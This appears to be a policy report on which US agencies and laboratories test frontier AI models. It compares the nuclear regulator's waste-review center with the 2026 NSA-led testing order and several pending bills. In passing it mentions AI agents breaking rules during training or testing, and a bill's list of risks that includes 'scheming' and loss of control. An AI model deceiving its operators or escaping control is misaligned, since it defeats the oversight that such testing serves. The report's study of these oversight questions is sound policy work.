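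In October 1987 the commission hired Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a nonprofit in San Antonio, Texas, to run an FFRDC called the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. The staff had proposed the idea to the commission in 1985. *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, a paper from the time, calls the process of setting it up "long and arduous".

The center removed the most serious conflict of interest, because DOE no longer controlled the experts who were preparing to review its application. The commission also controlled which other customers the center could accept. The promise of long-term work helped with hiring, and Callan reports that the center attracted top graduates and, later, leading nuclear experts.

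The center did not end the commission's reliance on DOE's laboratories. Its charter limited it largely to waste, so the commission still bought other work from those laboratories, including MELCOR, a program for modeling reactor accidents, from Sandia. Even on waste, the separation was incomplete. NRC staff later planned to use Sandia's results when reviewing environmental studies of storage and disposal sites, although Sandia was about to take on a role in DOE's waste program. The staff promised to follow the conflict-of-interest rules.

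The center was also expensive. NRC contract records show that the commission committed about $10.8 million to its high-level waste work in fiscal year 1998, rising to about $13 million in 2000. That is more than $20 million a year in 2026 prices, over twice CAISSI's regular budget, for experts in one narrow field. Replacing the laboratories' equipment would have cost far more. Callan estimated that some facilities, such as shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control, would each cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

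In 1998 the commission looked for other ways to avoid the laboratories, in case it gained broad power to regulate DOE's own sites. It asked companies and universities whether they could take over work in 28 technical areas, and 72 of them replied. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reports what the staff found:

| What the search found | Technical areas |
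|---|---|
| At least one capable supplier with no apparent conflict | 17 |
| Capable suppliers, all with possible conflicts | 7 |
| No capable supplier outside the laboratories | 4 |

Every company that replied could do the work in criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. But all of them had a conflict of interest, because they had gained their relevant experience through extensive work at DOE's nuclear sites.

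Callan thought a dedicated FFRDC offered the best chance of avoiding conflicts while DOE held only a few licences. A year later, Travers proposed to keep using waivers and to expand the Texas center only where waivers weren't enough. This would let the commission keep using DOE's experts and buildings, though Callan had warned that frequent waivers might damage the credibility of its conflict rules.

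### When the waste money ran short

The center got most of its money from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's yearly share of the Nuclear Waste Fund, according to the commission's inspector general. Nuclear power companies had paid into the fund, but the commission could spend only what Congress released each year, so the center depended on political support for a repository.

Early signs of trouble appeared in December 1994, when the commission asked its staff to look again at the funding and at whether they and the center had the expertise to review DOE's revised plans. The staff responded by narrowing the program to the issues that most affected how well the repository would contain the waste (NRC 1996).

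DOE finally applied in June 2008 for a licence to build the repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration halted the project's funding and moved to withdraw the application in March 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2017). After more than 22 years, the center had lost most of its purpose.

Nevada's nuclear waste office, NWPO (2019), recounts that the commission later resumed its review with limited funds and that its staff issued the safety report in 2015. Five years after DOE tried to withdraw the application, enough people still understood it to finish the report. It is hard to establish how many of them were at the Texas center, or how many of the center's waste specialists had left by then.

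The center survived by taking on other subjects. It helped the commission review DOE's decisions about less radioactive waste, and a contract notice from SAM Daily (2023) also lists work on storing, transporting and reprocessing spent fuel, and on advanced fuels. World Nuclear News' *NRC renews contract for waste support centre* reports that one later five-year contract was worth up to $52 million, or at most $10.4 million a year on average for all this work. That is slightly less than the center received for high-level waste alone in 1998, even before adjusting for inflation.

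The center's staff now also work for other agencies, companies and foreign governments, as SwRI's *Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (CNWRA) Services* explains. The outside work probably helps keep experts employed when the commission has little for them to do. But it also brings back some of the risk the center was meant to remove, since a company that hires the center might later need the commission's approval. The commission has to watch for this, and its inspector general has recommended better procedures and training for overseeing the center's contract (NRC OIG's *Evaluation of NRC's Oversight of the Agency's Federally Funded Research and Development Center Contract* (2018)).

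### What carries over to AI

The nuclear waste case is most relevant to AI models that DOE builds itself. If a Genesis team trained a biology model and CAISSI asked a DOE laboratory to test it, the laboratory would be judging its own department's product, much as it would have at Yucca Mountain. CAISSI would need testers outside DOE's control. The conflict is weaker when the model belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, because DOE is then a partner and a user.

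Callan's task-by-task approach would work for AI too. A laboratory that does research with OpenAI can still provide secure rooms and computers. It can also write private chemistry questions, because CAISSI can put the same questions to every company's model. CAISSI should be more careful about letting that laboratory decide how hard to test OpenAI's model and whether the model's answers are dangerous. CAISSI could leave those decisions to its own staff, or ask a laboratory with no OpenAI project to repeat part of the test.

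Callan also considered having DOE set aside a laboratory that would take its assignments only from the commission. DOE could similarly set aside a team at Livermore to work only for CAISSI. Callan doubted that DOE would let another agency direct work at a laboratory without DOE's review or turn away conflicting DOE projects. DOE might object even more today, since it wants the same AI specialists for Genesis.

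Hiring private companies would often replace one conflict with another. Many firms that know how to test AI also sell their services to AI developers, just as the nuclear contractors had worked for DOE. For nuclear weapon design, no company could replace the laboratories. CAISSI would have to use the conflicted experts, record why no one else was suitable, and limit the conflict as far as it can, as the commission does with a waiver.

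The commission's legal power is the biggest difference between the two cases. Nobody can run a commercial reactor without a licence from the commission, so applicants have to hand over their data, and their opponents can challenge the commission's experts at a hearing. AI developers share their models voluntarily. If a laboratory with close ties to a developer found that developer's model safe, outsiders would have no hearing at which to question the testers. CAISI also has no equivalent of section 170A, since Congress never wrote CAISI's duties into law.

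Because access to models is voluntary, testers' ties to developers are also harder to give up. The commission could keep its waste experts independent of DOE and still see DOE's application. NNSA, by contrast, got Claude through its partnership with Anthropic. If DOE banned such partnerships, its testers would have fewer conflicts of interest but might lose access to some models.

The commission could spend two years setting up its waste center in Texas because DOE didn't apply for another 21 years, whereas a separate AI center would have models to test from the start. The waste center lost most of its work when DOE gave up on Yucca Mountain. An AI center would test models from several developers, so it wouldn't lose most of its work if one company dropped out.

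## The 2026 executive order and proposals to change who tests

No American body has a settled claim to testing AI for the government, and in 2026 the president and members of Congress tried to divide the work differently. In June President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, a leading role in testing AI models for hacking risks. In Congress, two senators want DOE to test every large model, and a larger group wants to write CAISSI into law with two to ten times its present budget.

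### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of computer networks. For example, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The part on testing gave the same three agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. A model whose abilities exceed a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

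The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A partner might be a power company that wants to find weaknesses in its network before attackers can use the same model. The developer can refuse at any step, because the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

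The 30 days apply only to models already above the threshold. Someone has to test a model first to find out whether it qualifies, and the order sets no time limit for that. A developer who approaches the NSA a week before launch may have to delay the launch or go ahead without an answer.

The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and Pentagon officials. The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. It first gives that task to the three agencies together, then has the NSA's director make "such a determination", which could refer to the threshold, the choice of models, or both. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, thinks the agencies agree on the threshold and the NSA applies it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the NSA's director does both. Either way, the NSA probably has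 the most influence, since it knows more about hacking than the Treasury does.

The Commerce Department has a smaller role. The three agencies must consult it, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmarks and the framework. But the order doesn't include it among those the NSA is to consult about a particular model, and never mentions CAISI.

CAISSI and the NSA still work together. In October, they and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices draw on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, so some of its knowledge is reaching the NSA independently of the order.

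The order doesn't mention DOE or its laboratories either, though they could take part under a phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate". The omission makes some sense, because the order's benchmarks cover only hacking and the weapons laboratories' rarest knowledge is about nuclear weapons. But it leaves chemical, biological and nuclear testing dependent on CAISSI's agreements and on partnerships like the one between NNSA and Anthropic.

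The order also provides no new money, and CISA, one of the three lead agencies, is shrinking. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that CISA has lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and that the president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $707 million.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and on Monday 3 August a White House official announced that they had done so on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but the White House didn't publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House also didn't say when companies would start using the framework. Talks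 on the next steps had begun by 4 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because test questions stay useful for longer when they are private. But without revealing any questions, the NSA could publish how many models it had assessed, how long each assessment took and which developers took part.

In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*, Hale (2026) reports on a September lawsuit over the framework's missing details. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is among the framework's critics. The corruption allegation is unproven, but as long as the framework stays unpublished, outsiders can't check whether officials treat one developer more leniently than another.

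Secrecy about tests also began before this order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI could still publish some of its work, at least until the summer, whereas the NSA's process is classified from the start.

Public accounts of a model going through the framework are hard to find. The closest is a reported White House request that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The order likewise puts the government first and other partners later, but the request may have been a separate decision.

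### Outside assessors for the NSA's decisions

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan Liu to add a second opinion to the NSA's testing. Liu objects that if the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. For example, if the NSA's testers allowed a model too few tokens, the model might fall below the threshold, and nobody else would rerun the test.

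Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would designate some FFRDCs as assessors. The candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The assessors would report to cleared federal agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu takes the idea from FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor checks a service's security before officials authorise it. Unlike FedRAMP assessors, which cloud companies normally hire themselves, the FFRDCs wouldn't depend on AI developers for money.

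The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a small bank can't find out how to qualify for early access to a model. Liu's plan would also have NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The plan's main advantage is speed. The centers already have contracts with the Defense Department, secure buildings and technical staff, whereas NIST needed 17 months to set up its cybersecurity FFRDC. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment takes time and money but considers both manageable because so much is already in place.

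The weakness is that these centers are independent of the developers but not of the NSA. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, sponsors all four centers, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. If Lincoln Laboratory concluded that the NSA's threshold was far too high, it would have to tell officials in the department that reviews the laboratory's agreement every five years. This dependence would pose less risk if the assessors had to send each report to CAISSI and the NSA at the same time. NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE also manages, could do some of the work because its sponsor is in a different department.

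The plan also relies on the centers' past work in AI and cybersecurity, which doesn't prove that they can get a frontier model to show its full ability. The Defense Department could check this cheaply by having each center test DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, and compare the results with CAISI's published scores. If the model's hacking score were much lower in a center's test than in CAISI's, that center would need to improve its testing before it could correct the NSA.

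### A compulsory program at DOE

Every arrangement so far depends on the developer's consent. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make testing compulsory. It would give the energy secretary 90 days to start an AI evaluation program within the Department of Energy.

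The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would be almost exactly at the threshold, since 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶.

A developer can work out this number before training starts, which isn't possible with the NSA's secret threshold. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. If a better method halved the computing needed, a developer could train an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law.

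Developers above the threshold would have to take part and give DOE whatever it needed for the program, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. That is much deeper access than CAISI can demand. Nobody could offer a covered system to outsiders, or release it for download, without complying. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, which is less than 4% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The fine would also be difficult to collect from a Chinese company that put its model online.

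The tests would be classified and would cover more than weapons risks. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes significant harm to civil liberties and labour markets, which would be hard to test for in a laboratory. DOE would need red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, independent assessors and blind evaluations. If a blind evaluation means that the testers don't know whose model they have, it would help with DOE's conflicts of interest, though testers may recognise the maker from the model's writing style.

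DOE would then give the developer a formal report. The bill requires developers to take part in testing but not to pass, so a developer could still sell a model that DOE found could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The senators leave the decision about stronger rules to Congress. Within 360 days, DOE would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing or a new agency, and then update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

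The bill does not mention the national laboratories. The secretary could hire new staff or contractors instead, but 90 days is so short that DOE would probably have to start with people it already employs or funds. As the sponsor of Livermore and Los Alamos, DOE could give either lab the work without the certifications and transfers of money that an order from an outside agency requires.

The text also has no rule on conflicts of interest, although DOE partners with most of the companies it would test. The text authorises no money either, and testing 20 models would cost about $16 million at the earlier estimate of about $781,000 per laboratory evaluation.

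The Senate sent S. 2938 to its commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. An earlier bill to expand DOE's role, the Department of Energy AI Act, lapsed in the same way in January 2025. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced it in 2024, mainly to build up DOE's own AI research.

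### Bills to put CAISSI into law

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is the bill with the clearest support in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three other Republicans. The draft from two days earlier would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by law, so a commerce secretary could no longer change its name or basic duties without Congress.

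Testing would remain voluntary. The center would make agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests, including for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It would have to consult the energy secretary and others. It would also have the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access might have helped in the dispute over Mythos and Fable, when officials seem to have paid little attention to CAISSI's tests.

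The draft gives unwelcome results less protection. The director could publish an evaluation but wouldn't have to, and would have no fixed term or safeguard against dismissal. The secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, but wouldn't have to include the center's findings about particular models.

The draft's confidentiality rule could cause more trouble. It would bar every part of government from using information a developer gave the center to regulate that developer's related activities. This would encourage companies to share, because they could show the center a flaw without giving officials grounds to punish them. But if the center found that an unreleased model was very good at attacking power grids, and the Commerce Department then restricted the model's export, the developer might argue that the finding came from information it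 had supplied. The draft doesn't make clear whether the center's own test results would count as information from the developer.

The draft authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although the center's legal basis would expire after five years. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's funding has stayed at $10 million for three years.

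The center could also pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary, just under $300,000. That is about 50% more than NIST's current ceiling, but less than a new PhD graduate can earn at an AI company, according to the estimate given earlier.

At a committee meeting on 25 June, Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* that the chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but didn't want the sum to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

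At $450,000 per person, the figure assumed earlier for laboratory staff, $20 million would pay for about 44 people and $100 million for about 222, with nothing left for computing. The $100 million would exceed UK AISI's yearly funding of about $88 million.

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, with amendments that add standards for AI agents and have the center follow trends in AI systems that do AI research. In July Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that CAISSI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty". These temporary staff would bring fresh knowledge of frontier models, but CAISSI would have to keep replacing them.

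The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would give roles to both a center at NIST and the national laboratories. Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. The center would mostly develop voluntary guidelines and test methods. NIST and DOE would have a year to set up a joint testbed program, which could use the laboratories' computers and experts. They would give priority to security vulnerabilities, including hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and would use classified testbeds at the laboratories if necessary.

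S. 3952 therefore comes closest of these bills to creating a formal partnership between CAISSI and a weapons laboratory, but its confidentiality rule may hinder that partnership. Only the company and NIST could have access to content that the company supplied voluntarily and marked as confidential. Read literally, this rule could keep a chemist at Livermore from seeing an unreleased model that NIST wanted help testing. The sponsors could fix this by extending access to the laboratory staff who carry out the test.

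Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger measure, the Great American AI Act. Their draft, released on 4 June, is nearly 270 pages long. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would put CAISSI into law with $100 million a year for three years. DOE, NIST and the National Science Foundation would set up a testbed program, and large developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the government.

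The draft has serious opponents, mainly because it would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the ban would last three years and that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes objections from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Neither group criticizes the testing center in its statement. H.R. 9363 leaves out the ban on state laws, which probably helps explain its unanimous vote.

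None of these bills would immediately create a separate testing agency. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study whether the center should become an agency within the department. The nearest thing to a new institution is the National AI Laboratory that FAS has proposed in another paper. This FFRDC would work for the Commerce Department, measure and evaluate AI models, and develop the benchmarks behind international standards. It would have to be built from scratch, but unlike the Defense Department's centers, it would have a sponsor outside the NSA's chain of command.

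### The proposals side by side

The first row shows the order already in force.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays | Must companies take part? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, Treasury and CISA, for hacking only | NSA's director, on which models are covered | The agencies, from existing budgets | No | Benchmarks are classified; framework unpublished in August |
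| Outside assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | Defense Department FFRDCs | Cleared federal agencies | Probably the Defense Department | No | Criteria for trusted partners |
| National AI Laboratory (FAS) | A new FFRDC | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | An FFRDC couldn't compel them | Benchmarks and methods for use in standards |
| S. 2938 | DOE, with outside assessors where feasible | Congress, on any further rules | DOE, with no sum authorised | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No public report required; findings go to developers and Congress |
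| H.R. 9363 (June draft) | A center at NIST | Developers, on release | Commerce Department, $20 million a year | No | Standards; evaluations if the director chooses |
| S. 3952 | A center at NIST, plus DOE's laboratories | Developers, on release | NIST and DOE; no sum in the section creating the center | No | Guidelines; combined results if officials choose |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A center at NIST, plus shared testbeds | Not clear from public summaries | Commerce Department, $100 million a year for the center | They must report serious incidents | Voluntary guidelines and standards |

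Of the three bills members have introduced, only S. 2938 would require a developer to hand over a model, and none would let the testers block a release because of a bad result. The Congressional Research Service mentions another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would also require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

The bills could also complement each other. S. 2938 would let DOE demand a model's weights, which CAISSI has no legal power to do, but DOE might not have enough people who know how to elicit the model's abilities. H.R. 9363 would add staff to CAISSI and keep together a team that already knows how to test frontier models, but the team could still have no models to test if developers declined to provide them.

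### Company auditors and the next report

The administration may instead have companies arrange most of the testing and the government check it. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several layers of checks. Each company has its own controls for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, a second internal team makes sure those controls work, and the company also accepts audits and third-party evaluations.

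Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors could report to a company's board, while officials kept the power to verify their findings and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This would require fewer government testers than S. 2938 would, but they would have to be skilled enough to recognize a poor audit.

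Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what role is left for government testing if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which quotes Koepke, notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or dismiss them. Developers can currently limit government testers' access too, but they can't dismiss CAISI's staff. CAISI's staff can also compare models from rival companies, which an auditor working for one company may not be able to do.

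The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks and on standards for advanced models, among other subjects. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Trahan objected that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The current Congress will have ended about four weeks earlier, so legislators who wait for the report before voting will have to reintroduce their bills.
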